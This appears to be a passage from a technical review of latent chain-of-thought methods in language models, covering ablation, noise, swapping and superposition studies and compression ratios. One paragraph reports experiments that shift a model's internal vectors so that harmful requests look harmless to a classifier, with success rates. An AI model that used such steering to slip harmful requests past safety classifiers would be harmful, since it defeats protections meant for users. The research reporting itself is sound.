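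Ablations on the 8B model support this. Accuracy was 68.8% with the mixture and 45.3% with raw hidden states. Replacing the latent states with pause tokens gave 61.6%, about the same as a written chain of thought, so using raw hidden states was worse than using no latent states.

The evidence that collapse caused the low scores is weaker. It consists of a three-dimensional plot of twenty problems, and such a plot can hide small differences that still affect the model's output. The 3B and 8B models also differ in both size and weight sharing. Training a small model without weight sharing would help show which difference matters.

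### States that look alike across steps

The Coconut failures that led to SIM-CoT began when Wei and colleagues increased the number of latent states. Accuracy rose as they went from one reasoning step in latent form to four. At five, training became unstable, and in the worst case accuracy dropped to 12.5%. They measured the average distance between all pairs of states within a question,

$$\mathrm{Dist} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_2,$$

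and the average distance from the states to the centre of the word embeddings. In a five-step model that trained normally, both averages were 28.34. In a failed five-step model, the states were only 4.21 apart but 39.39 from the centre. They had moved away together.

These distances give a rough angle between two states as seen from the centre. In the normal model, two states and the centre form an equilateral triangle, so the angle is about 60 degrees. In the failed model, it is about 6 degrees. With SIM-CoT's reconstruction loss, the distances were 32.81 and 29.80, which gives about 67 degrees.

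The reconstruction loss directly penalises identical latent states. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical, the decoder would have to make the same prediction for both steps, 3×12=36 and 36−5=31. At best it could give each equation a probability of ½, so the loss would average at least one bit per step. An answer-only loss has no such penalty.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of guidance at each step. That fits the improvement, but the collapsed model had already failed, so its merged states could be either a cause or a result of the broken training. The weak gradients that later states receive under an answer loss may also contribute. Another five-step model turned out normal, so five steps is a point where training starts to become unreliable rather than a fixed limit.

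### How the states move from step to step

A single average distance doesn't show when the states stop changing. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, measured each move separately. They ran four released GPT-2 models (Coconut and CODI, each with and without SIM-CoT's loss) on 8,792 GSM8k problems and recorded six states per problem. They then compared the length of each move with the length of the one before:

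$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

The moves are getting longer when $\lambda$ is positive and shorter when it is negative. CODI's moves stayed about the same length or shrank slightly. With SIM-CoT's loss, they shrank steadily. Coconut's move from the second state to the third was unusually short, and was followed by a sharp positive spike in $\lambda$.

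Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the short move as possible premature convergence and the spike as the model exploring several reasoning paths. But a short move followed by an ordinary one produces a spike automatically. Moves of length 30, 10 and 30 give $\lambda=-1.1$ and then $+1.1$. The spike may therefore be the same event as the short move, counted a second time. (Their summary also says that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, whereas their measurements show slightly longer paths for correct answers in every model.)

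Latent states can become similar without hurting the model. In CODI with SIM-CoT's loss, they grow steadily more similar, yet this loss tends to raise accuracy. Most GSM8k-Aug problems need two to four steps, so a model with SIM-CoT's loss often has states left over that just repeat its answer. It is harmless for states to stop changing once the calculation is finished, but not after the first step of a three-step problem.

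In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found that latent states with little effect on the output of their GPT-2 models were often nearly static from one step to the next, while influential states changed in a more structured way. They had to intervene to find out which states were influential.

### Removing the states

The simplest intervention is to set the number of latent steps to zero, so the model answers immediately. Cui and colleagues did this with Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. On GSM8k, accuracy generally rose with the number of steps, so the states helped. On ProsQA, changing the number of steps, even to zero, made almost no difference for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT. Only CoLaR depended on its states there, and its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing without them.

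Aswal and colleagues found the same difference between the two tasks with GPT-2. Removing Coconut's states lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8k. Removing CODI's states left its ProsQA accuracy at 80.0% and lowered its GSM8k accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%.

Removing the latent states raised GSM8k accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1% in one of their models, a version of Coconut that sometimes saw examples from other stages of the curriculum during training. Some of those examples have a full written chain and no latent states, so the model probably went back to writing out its reasoning, a method that scored 41.9% in their tests. If so, the removal test compared latent reasoning with written reasoning rather than with no reasoning.

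### Adding noise

Cui and colleagues' noise test leaves the states in place and corrupts only the latent input just before the answer. Each component of the noise had a standard deviation of 100, so for Llama's 2,048 components the noise vector had a length of about 4,500, while the latent states had an average length of 44. For comparison, they corrupted the last token of a written chain in the same way. These are the results for the one-billion-parameter Llama, in percent:

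| Method | GSM8k, clean | GSM8k, noisy | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97 | 20.61 | 99.40 | 99.40 |
| CODI | 55.57 | 27.45 | 100.00 | 99.60 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03 | 10.08 | 100.00 | 97.60 |
| CoLaR | 25.23 | 3.32 | 98.20 | 60.92 |
| Written chain | 61.74 | 0.03 | 90.60 | 0.40 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that Coconut and CODI rely most on shortcuts, and that targets tied to the written steps, as in SIM-CoT and CoLaR, make shortcuts less likely.

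Coconut still answered 99.4% of ProsQA questions correctly when noise made one input about a hundred times its normal size, so it didn't need what that input contained. The noise might have left earlier states intact, but removing all the latent states gave the same result on ProsQA.

A low score is much harder to interpret. Adding noise to the last token of the written chain cuts accuracy on GSM8k to 0.03%, even though the earlier steps are still readable and a Llama trained without any chain gets about 31%. Losing the information in one token can't explain so large a fall. The written chain's 0.4% on ProsQA is also far below guessing, so the noise must have broken the output, as it did in Cui and colleagues' modified Coconut.

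The same applies to SIM-CoT and CoLaR on GSM8k. A drop from 56% to about 31% could mean that the model lost its latent reasoning and had to answer directly. That doesn't fully explain a drop to 10%, so either the noise damaged the output or the model never learned to answer directly. SIM-CoT's larger fall therefore doesn't prove that its states contain more reasoning than CODI's. CODI's result is the easiest in the table to interpret. Its 27.45% is close to both its score with its states removed and the no-chain score, so CODI can answer the easier problems without its states and seems to need them for the rest.

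### What the models do instead on ProsQA

Attention provides a third kind of evidence. Cui and colleagues listed the ten tokens that received the most attention as Coconut wrote each part of its answer, leaving out the single most attended token, which attracts attention regardless of the question. All ten were in the question in a ProsQA example, while most were latent states in a GSM8k example. Both examples were hand-picked, and attention can miss indirect influence, since an answer can attend to a marker that has already taken in information from the latent states. Still, both examples agree with the removal and noise tests.

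The GPT-2 result is less certain, because Cui and colleagues report Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA under noise as 89.0% in one table and 97.8% in another. Either way, the model kept most of its accuracy.

They suggest that ProsQA is vulnerable because its logic is simple and its patterns repeat, so a model can learn surface cues. That may be part of the explanation, but a model can also bypass the latent states and still reason. Coconut's training stages raise ProsQA accuracy even with nothing in the gap, so they must teach the model something it can apply directly to the question. This could include using its ordinary layers to find the path through the rules.

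### States that aren't needed but still have an effect

Aswal and colleagues point out that surviving removal doesn't show that the states had no influence while they were there. A model may have two ways of reaching an answer and fall back on one when the other disappears. To test this, they used *causal tracing*, a version of the method that Liang and Pan applied to CODI. They ran the model on a partner question with a different answer, replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from the original question, and measured how far this restored the original output:

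$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{partner}}}.$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output probabilities. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. For the pens problem, the partner could be the 14-pen version. If copying the latent states from the 12-pen run into the 14-pen run moved the output from 74 back to 62, the states would have a strong effect.

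On ProsQA, copying the latent states recovered nothing in any model, while copying the question's activations recovered a lot. The states there were neither needed nor influential. On GSM8k, copying all the latent states together gave the strongest recovery for both Coconut and CODI, even though the input still contained the wrong question. CODI's 25.6% after removal thus shows that it can reach some answers another way, not that it leaves its states unused when it has them.

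### Swapping states between questions

A state from another question is a more natural input than random noise, so it is less likely to break the model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped latent states between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They had trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters to use five latent states, and they swapped written chains in the same way for comparison. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the share of Coconut's answers that changed:

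| Model | Written chain, own | Written chain, swapped | Coconut, own | Coconut, swapped | Coconut answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

With Llama 3, swapping the latent states changed nearly 18% of the answers but didn't change accuracy, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. The states influenced the choice of answer but carried no information that made it more accurate.

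The experiment puts Coconut at a disadvantage, though. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on ProntoQA, the logical deduction test, so training did not teach the states to hold useful information about exam questions. The models can also answer many MMLU questions from memory. And a swapped written chain may explicitly argue for the wrong option, which would lower accuracy more than losing information alone.

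They also tried to steer the models by training a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors, then shifting the vectors just enough to make a harmful request look harmless. Shifting the written chain changed the response as intended in 50% of cases for Llama 3 and 58% for Llama 2. Shifting the latent states worked in 5% of cases for Llama 3 and 0% for Llama 2. But a written chain is usually much longer than the five latent positions, which may give the shift more places to act.

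Zhang and colleagues also use "shortcut" in a second sense. They trained models on data with planted clues, such as correct answers that fell more often on certain options, and report that Coconut consistently learned to follow the clues. This differs from bypassing the latent states, because a model could compute with its states and still rely on a bias in the data.

Noise and swapping tests can give opposite results on the same model. *CALR* (2026) tested a visual reasoning model called RoT, which scored 0.43 normally and 0.01 when its latent states were removed or randomised. It scored 0.42 with states from another question and 0.43 with the same constant states for every question. RoT needed suitable states in those positions, but they didn't have to come from the question it was answering. The noise test alone would have suggested that RoT reasons in its latent states.

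The most demanding test is to replace a question's latent states with those from a different question and see whether the answer changes to match. In the pens problem, putting in the states from the 14-pen version should change the answer from 62 to 74, even though the question still says 12. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that the answer followed the injected thought in its own method, FLaRe, 91% of the time at one stage and 76% at the other. These rates cover only pairs of questions that the model had already answered correctly. They were lower when the test included the other pairs, because harder questions often produced incorrect thoughts.

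## Do continuous thoughts hold several reasoning paths at once or commit to one?

A latent state that determines the answer may still hold only one line of reasoning. Hao and colleagues argue that a single continuous thought in Coconut can hold several candidate next steps, so the model can follow them in parallel. This is called *superposition*.

### The search tree in ProsQA

A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one word at a time, and a bad early choice can lead to a dead end. In an example from Hao and colleagues, Alex belongs directly to four invented categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. The model that wrote out its reasoning got stuck and then made up a rule that wasn't in the question.

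Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut after one or two thoughts, made it write the rest of its reasoning, and recorded the probability of each category it could write first. After one thought, the most probable category was lempus, at 0.33. After two, it was rorpus, at 0.87, and rorpus follows from grimpus, not from lempus. If Coconut had committed to lempus, it would have continued from there. They therefore compare the process to *breadth-first search*, which checks every option one step away before any option two steps away.

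Across the test set, the second and third most probable categories often had substantial probability after the first thought, and less after the second thought. Hao and colleagues think delaying the choice helps because categories near the end of a chain of rules are easier to judge. In their measurements, the probabilities separated right categories from wrong ones more clearly near the end of a chain.

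But these probabilities describe what the model would write next, not what the thought contains. A model that writes out its chain of thought also gives all four categories some probability before it picks one. The switch to grimpus's branch is better evidence, but the model can still see the question, so it could have worked out the path again at the second step. GPT-2 trained with Coconut also answers ProsQA about as well without its thoughts, so it doesn't need the thoughts to search.

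Zou, Xiong and Liu build a theory on the claim that continuous thoughts hold several reasoning paths at once. They measure commitment by the probability of the most likely next token. They argue that low commitment helps a model explore but lets small errors build up in arithmetic, because the model never resets its state by choosing a token. Their main evidence that it helps exploration is Coconut's lead over written chains on ProsQA, but nearly all of that lead comes from the training stages, not the continuous thoughts.

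### One vector for a set of nodes

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vector can support this kind of search in principle. The paper studies graph reachability, the problem underlying ProsQA, in which the model gets a list of one-way connections and a starting node and must identify which of two other nodes is reachable from the starting node.

Take a graph with the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→G, and ask whether A leads to E or to G. In their construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

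$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} e(v),$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $|V_c|$ is the size of that set. The embeddings all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the model can measure how much of a node a thought contains by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Amount of each |
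|---|---|---|
| $z_0$ | A | 1 |
| $z_1$ | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| $z_2$ | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

Two layers are enough to get from each row to the next. The first layer copies both ends of each connection onto a marker token that follows it in the prompt. In the second layer, attention compares the thought with the starting node of each connection. $z_1$ contains 0.58 each of B and C, so it attends to B→D, C→D and C→E, which adds D and E to the thought. It contains none of F, so it puts little attention on F→G. A final filter removes small amounts of noise and equalizes the remaining amounts, which would otherwise differ because D is added twice, from B and from C.

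After two thoughts, the model compares E and G with $z_2$. Since $z_2$ contains E but not G, the answer is E. A model that writes one node at a time might go from A to B to D and then have to go back.

The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's *diameter*, the longest distance between two connected nodes. With a fixed number of layers, the best known method for written chains takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written chains need that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

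The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Zhu and colleagues set them by hand, assuming that each node is a single token and that the embeddings are exactly perpendicular. Exactly perpendicular embeddings need at least as many components as the vocabulary has tokens, and GPT-2's have far fewer. Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions can be enough in practice, but then the overlaps between many nodes could add up to noise.

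### Why one example path can spread the weight

The training data usually show just one path, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse this using a simplified model with one adjustable number, $\mu$, that sets how strongly a thought attends to connections from nodes it already contains. If the current thought contains an amount $\lambda_v$ of each node $v$, the next one contains

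$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu\sum_{u\to v}\lambda_u .$$

The sum covers the connections that lead to $v$ from nodes in the thought. If $\mu$ is positive, every node within one more step gets some weight.

Suppose the example path in the small graph is A→C→E. After one thought, training rewards the model for predicting E. Raising $\mu$ makes E more probable, but it raises D's probability more, because two connections lead to D. By the equations in *Emergence of Superposition*, E's probability peaks at $\mu\approx1.15$ for this graph. Beyond that, D gains so much that E becomes less probable, so training stops raising $\mu$. The model then gives D about 23%, E about 12%, and B and C 21% each, with the rest going to A, F and G. It keeps several options because it has no way to single out E.

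If the example path ends at D instead, $\mu$ grows without limit and D eventually gets nearly all the probability. So even in this theory, the model sometimes commits to one path, depending on which path the dataset contains.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a loss that accepts any reachable node,

$$-\log\sum_{v\in V_{c+1}}p(v).$$

This seems to encourage exploration, but a model that puts all its probability on D satisfies it perfectly. Here too, $\mu$ grows without limit.

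The analysis replaces the softmax in attention with a linear function, starts after the first layer has learned to copy, and assumes that earlier thoughts already contain the right nodes. Most importantly, the model can't look ahead. Its one adjustable number lets it extend the set of nodes it has reached, but it can't learn that E is on the way to the answer and D isn't.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps, with one token per node. The model was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts, while the same model with written chains got about 75% and a 12-layer model with written chains got 83%. In a related experiment, they trained the model to use only two thoughts, but it also attended to the right connections for a third and fourth.

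Even this model increasingly favoured the example path. At the first step, connections on that path got an average attention score of 2.54, while all connections from the newest nodes averaged 2.12. By the fourth step, these averages were 2.23 and 0.61.

### A hundred continuations

Cui and colleagues tested the claim on arithmetic, using GPT-2 with their improved Coconut training. They ran the model for a fixed number of latent steps, then had it write the rest of its solution 100 times with random sampling. For comparison, a model that writes its chain wrote the same number of steps without randomness before sampling the rest. They counted the distinct results at the next step and in the final answer, and averaged the counts over GSM8k problems:

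| Steps before sampling | Next step, latent | Next step, written | Final answer, latent | Final answer, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 | 28.35 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 | 25.50 | 6.59 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 | 21.82 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 | 17.74 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 | 15.84 | 1.37 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that a latent state can encode more possibilities than text, but that the model doesn't strictly do breadth-first search. In such a search, the number of possibilities should keep growing with each latent step, but it falls, which they call implicit pruning.

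The first conclusion doesn't follow, because an uncertain model also produces varied answers. The pens problem has two good routes, one through 31 and one through 72, and both end at 62. A state that held both routes would lead only to 62, while a state that left the model unsure whether 36−5 is 31 or 30 would lead to both 62 and 60. Each GSM8k problem has one correct answer, so at most one of the nearly 16 distinct answers after five latent steps is correct.

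The comparison also makes written reasoning look less varied than it is. The first steps are written without randomness, so they are the same in all 100 attempts, and the count leaves out other steps the model might have written. After five written steps, most problems are finished and the model only has to copy the last result, whereas the latent model has to produce the answer from vectors that may be imprecise.

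The falling counts aren't good evidence of pruning either. These problems are short, so there is less left to vary as the model approaches the answer. The number of options also doesn't always grow in breadth-first search, since different routes can meet at the same value.

At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82.3% of problems after one latent step, compared with 62.2% after one written step. After five steps, the figures were 69.1% and 44.1%. But a right answer with only a 1% chance per sample would still appear at least once in 100 samples 63% of the time.

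Taking the most common answer is a better test of whether the model favours the right one. By this measure, accuracy fell from 44.2% after one step to 39.4% after five for latent reasoning, and from 44.1% to 43.6% for written reasoning. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the extra variety doesn't concentrate probability on the correct answer.

### Does stronger supervision reduce variety?

Cui and colleagues then compared four methods with all reasoning in latent form. They argue that closer supervision of the latent states prevents shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives. These are the average numbers of distinct final answers in 100 samples:

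| Method | Their classification | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Coconut | Weak supervision | 15.84 | 10.0 |
| CODI | Weak supervision | 12.96 | 6.39 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong supervision | 13.57 | 7.46 |
| CoLaR | Strong supervision | 3.21 | 7.63 |

The GPT-2 result depends almost entirely on CoLaR. On Llama, CoLaR's count of distinct answers more than doubles, and its gap with Coconut is small. SIM-CoT gives more varied answers than CODI on both models, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI has stronger shortcuts that limit its variety, but then supervision strength alone doesn't explain the results. The methods also differ in many other ways, and a count of distinct answers includes both alternatives and errors.

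Of the two accuracies reported for the improved Coconut on GPT-2, 41.06% and 34.09%, the lower is probably a copying mistake. The improved Coconut's most common answer was correct 39.42% of the time, and for the other three methods on GPT-2, this figure is within 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy. The higher accuracy fits that pattern much better.

### What pretrained models do with a mixture

A mixture of word embeddings is the simplest way to put several options into one vector. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, gave pretrained models a weighted average of word embeddings, such as 50% "blood", 25% "grass" and 25% "sky", then asked what colour it was. A model that preserved the mixture would answer red 50% of the time and green and blue 25% each. The actual probability of red, averaged over several sets of words and phrasings, was 99.5%.

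Backour then mixed pairs of words in varying proportions on 1,000 questions and looked at the hidden states. If $h(w)$ is the state for a mixture with weight $w$ on the first word, the recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w)=\frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\,h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the state lies along the line from one pure word to the other. A model that preserved every mixture would have $\alpha(w)=w$ and score 1. A model that jumped from one word to the other at one half would score 0. At the last layer, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.63, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13. Untrained networks with the same designs scored 0.82 and 0.61. The architecture distorts mixtures to some extent, and training makes this much worse, especially in larger models.

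Part of this may be a reasonable response to the question, since a model asked for one colour could sensibly name the colour of the largest ingredient. The recovered weight also reflects only one way of storing a mixture, and a state could keep the proportions in a direction that this measurement doesn't capture. Backour acknowledges that these mixtures may not represent every way a latent state could hold several possibilities.

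Backour also shows that a mixture can disappear even if the layers preserve it perfectly, when the method turns each state into token probabilities and feeds their mixture back in. With two candidate tokens, let $w$ be the weight on the first and $u=2w-1$, so $u$ is 0 for an even mixture and 1 or −1 for a pure token. The next value is

$$u' = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{b+Lu}{2}\Big).$$

$L$ measures how much the model's preference between the next two candidates depends on the token it just read, and $b$ is the part of that preference that doesn't depend on the token.

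If $b$ is zero, the result depends on whether $L$ is above or below 2. With $L=4$, a 60–40 mixture becomes about 98–2 after five steps. With $L=1$, it becomes 50.3–49.7, so a 60–40 mixture and a 40–60 one end up almost the same. In rollouts of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with about four billion parameters, $L$ stayed mostly above 2 and $b$ was much smaller, so the model usually turned a slight preference into near certainty.

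This result applies directly to Soft Thinking, which feeds back a mixture of word embeddings, but not to Coconut, which feeds back the hidden state without computing token probabilities. The result also defines success as keeping the proportions unchanged, whereas a useful search has to drop dead ends and add new options.

Soft Thinking may not mix tokens much to begin with. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured the weights Soft Thinking used with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The weights' average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96–4 split between two tokens. Replacing a mixture with its most probable token hardly changed the hidden states (average cosine similarity 0.996). When the weight was more evenly spread, it was often split between prepositions or punctuation marks.

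### Pretrained models and models trained from scratch

Backour also cites a broader finding by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues: signs of superposition appeared only in models trained from scratch. They compared Coconut models that started from pretrained language models with small ones that learned only a simplified ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy, in percent:

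| Model | Starting point | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pretrained | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Pretrained | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| 2 layers, 768 components | From scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 12 layers, 768 components | From scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer was already the most probable category before the first thought and stayed so throughout. In the models trained from scratch, the next category on the correct path was usually the most probable, but its wrong neighbours still had substantial probability.

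Zhu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case. Their model spreads its weight across several paths because it can't look ahead. Fine-tuned GPT-2 can apparently find the answer directly from the question, so it doesn't need to keep other paths open.

But the models differed in more than pretraining. Those trained from scratch had a simpler version of the task, with one token per node, and their curriculum never included a whole written chain. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained some models from scratch on written chains first, those models still showed signs of superposition, so learning to write chains doesn't by itself prevent it.

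Without thoughts, the models score well below chance, as they do in some of the noise tests, so these scores don't measure how much searching the thoughts do. This training probably never taught the models to answer without thoughts.

Vector size also mattered. Models with 64 components or fewer never exceeded 68.3%, even with 12 layers, and their thoughts added at most a few points. Zhu and colleagues' construction keeps three separate copies of every token's direction, so it needs at least 120 components for 40 symbols. However, a 12-layer model with 320 components got only 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, so having enough components for the construction doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

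### Which training targets favour one path?

Most training targets come from one written solution per question, but this doesn't always push a model toward one path. Suppose two next steps are equally good and the dataset picks one at random. Under the ordinary loss on text, a model that gives each step a probability of ½ has a loss of one bit every time. A model that is certain of one step has no loss half the time and a very large loss the other half, so its average loss is higher. If the model can tell from the question which step the dataset will contain, the loss is lowest when it commits to that step. GSM8k-Aug probably favours commitment, because its solutions tend to follow the order of the question.

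This applies to Coconut, which trains its thoughts only through the text that comes after them. SIM-CoT's reconstruction loss applies the same pressure to each state directly. If $z_2$ in the pens problem represented 36−5=31 and 36×2=72 equally, the decoder could give the reference step a probability of at most about ½.

CODI applies its matching loss just before the answer, when the model does not need alternative paths, so nothing in the loss requires the earlier states to hold more than one.

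Training with squared error on averaged embeddings can produce something that looks like superposition, because the best guess between two equally likely targets is their midpoint. But the model is never trained to continue from that midpoint.

Every correct path earns the same reward, but each attempt follows its own sequence of states, so different paths appear in separate attempts, not together in one vector.

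Zhu and colleagues also tested a target that rewards keeping several paths. After the model's k-th thought, they trained it to predict a random node exactly k steps from the start. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all such nodes. The two-layer model was again nearly perfect, and its thoughts weighted the nodes much like those of the model trained on one path. This training needs a list of the possible next steps, which is easy to generate for a graph, but for GSM8k-Aug someone would first have to write the alternative solutions.

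## How few latent steps can replace a written chain?

The *compression ratio* is the number of written reasoning tokens divided by the number of latent positions that replace them. If each number and symbol is one token, the chain for the pens problem has 15 tokens, so replacing it with three latent states gives a ratio of 5.

### What counts as a latent position

CODI uses six latent states and two marker tokens that open and close the latent part. Shen and colleagues count all eight positions. Their GPT-2 writes 25.1 tokens per problem after training on equations and 62.1 after training on sentences, so they report compression ratios of 3.1 and 7.8. If they counted only the latent states, the ratios would be 4.2 and 10.4.

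Yerram and colleagues count only the six states, not the markers, and the written chains in their tests are slightly longer. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, CODI therefore has a ratio of 4.5 by their figures and 3.2 by Shen and colleagues'. It makes sense to count the markers when measuring computation, because the model has to process them, but to leave them out when measuring how much text one state replaces.

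The sentence chains have the same calculations as the equation chains, with words around them, so the rise from 3.1 to 7.8 doesn't mean that the states do more reasoning. A high ratio can result from a wordy written chain.

CODI also uses six states for every problem, however short. On SVAMP, the Llama's written chains average 13 tokens, so replacing them with CODI's eight positions saves only about five tokens. C-MTP builds each state from a fixed number of tokens, so shorter written chains need fewer states. At four tokens per state, it used 2.4 states per problem on SVAMP and 6.9 on GSM-Hard, which has longer chains.

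### Compression and speed

Shen and colleagues timed GPT-2 on one problem at a time. It took 0.17 seconds with an equation chain, 0.36 seconds with a sentence chain and 0.062 seconds with CODI. They report that CODI was 2.7 times as fast as the equation chain and 5.9 times as fast as the sentence chain.

Both speed-ups are smaller than the compression ratios because the model still has to read the question and write the answer. A model that did only that took 0.035 seconds. Subtracting this from the other times leaves 0.135 seconds of reasoning for the equation chain and 0.027 for CODI, so CODI's reasoning alone was five times as fast.

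The fixed cost also limits the speedup from further compression. A model that skipped reasoning entirely would be only 4.9 times as fast as one that wrote equations. Halving CODI's latent reasoning time would save about 0.013 seconds, roughly a fifth of its total time.

Using fewer latent states also speeds up training, but less than proportionally. A CODI training step runs six latent passes in sequence, yet takes only about twice as long as a C-MTP step. Yerram and colleagues attribute this to stored keys and values, which let the model avoid reprocessing the question for each state.

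### How much a few vectors could hold

Chen and colleagues give upper bounds on what written and latent chains can carry:

$$H(C\mid x)\le N\log_2|\mathcal V|, \qquad H(\tilde L\mid x)\le T\,g\,d\,B.$$

The left-hand bound is for a written chain $C$ of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$, given the question $x$. The right-hand bound is for $T$ latent steps with $g$ vectors each. Each vector has $d$ components, and each component holds $B$ reliable bits. $\tilde L$ denotes the latent states rounded to that precision.

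A GPT-2 token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a chain of 25 tokens carries at most about 390. Assuming eight reliable bits per component, six vectors of 768 components could hold 36,864 bits, about 94 times as much. The exact number of bits per component matters little, because six vectors would match the chain's capacity at less than a tenth of a bit per component. At eight bits per component, one vector could hold about 16 times as much as the chain.

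By this measure, a single latent state should be enough for almost any GSM8k problem. But the bound only counts how many different messages a vector could represent. It doesn't show that the model can compute the right message, that later layers can read it, or that training will find weights that do either. To put the whole chain for the pens problem into $z_1$, the model would have to work out 36, then 31, then 62 in one pass through its layers.

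The bounds also measure only information that the question doesn't already provide. In Coconut and CODI, the question determines the latent states, so $H(\tilde L\mid x)$ is zero no matter how large the vectors are. The entropy of a written chain given the question is also zero when the model always picks the most probable token. A written chain is useful because it holds results the model has already worked out, and the bounds don't measure that benefit.

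### One vector or two per step

The experiments also suggest that a vector's capacity isn't the limit. With staged training and a reconstruction loss, GPT-2 did better with two vectors per step than with one, and Chen and colleagues conclude that compressing a step too far creates an information bottleneck. But a five-token step carries at most 78 bits, and by their own bound one vector could hold about 79 times that.

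The results from each training stage suggest a different explanation. In the first stage, when latent states replaced only the first written step, accuracy was 35.1% with one vector and 35.0% with two. When they also replaced the second step, accuracy was 31.6% with one and 35.1% with two, and the gap stayed between 3.5 and 4.9 points in the later stages. One vector was enough for a step that depends only on the question, but a second helped when one latent step had to build on another, probably because it adds another pass through the layers.

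Errors could also build up along the latent chain. When Chen and colleagues decoded frozen latent states back into written steps, recovery got worse toward the end of the chain for every method they tested. A second vector might slow this decline.

Even at a ratio of one, with a vector for every written token, GPT-2 did no better than with a written chain.

### Why accuracy peaks at six states

Shen and colleagues trained CODI and Coconut with different numbers of latent states. CODI was more accurate at every number, and both methods did best with six. They attribute this peak to the length of the problems. In their view, a model with fewer than six states can't represent all the steps, while a model with more has states that most problems don't need and a longer sequence that is harder to train.

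Accuracy fell with the extra states. It would have leveled off if they were merely unnecessary, so the difficulty of training must matter. Wei and colleagues' Coconut models also became unstable as the number of latent states grew.

Adding states in proportion to the number of steps doesn't solve the problem either. Yerram and colleagues trained separate CODI models on problems with two, three and four steps, using 4, 6 and 8 latent states. On new problems from the training templates, accuracy averaged 76%, 41% and 18%. C-MTP, with about as many states, scored 73%, 56% and 33%. Longer problems are harder for any model, so the fall isn't all due to latent reasoning, and the tests had no written chain for comparison. But CODI's accuracy fell much faster than C-MTP's, so part of its fall comes from how CODI is trained.

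### Packing more tokens into each state

CoLaR and C-MTP allow a more direct test, because the researcher sets how many written tokens each state replaces. These are Yerram and colleagues' results on GSM8k with the one-billion-parameter Llama. The length is the average number of written tokens or latent states:

| Method | Tokens per state | Equations: accuracy, % | Equations: length | Sentences: accuracy, % | Sentences: length |
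|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | – | 61.9 | 27.2 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| CODI | – | 53.0 | 6.0 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| CoLaR | 2 | 41.2 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| CoLaR | 3 | 32.7 | 9.0 | 19.9 | 23.3 |
| CoLaR | 4 | 29.6 | 6.8 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| C-MTP | 2 | 53.3 | 12.1 | 43.5 | 34.0 |
| C-MTP | 3 | 46.5 | 7.9 | 34.0 | 22.7 |
| C-MTP | 4 | 40.7 | 5.8 | 25.6 | 17.1 |

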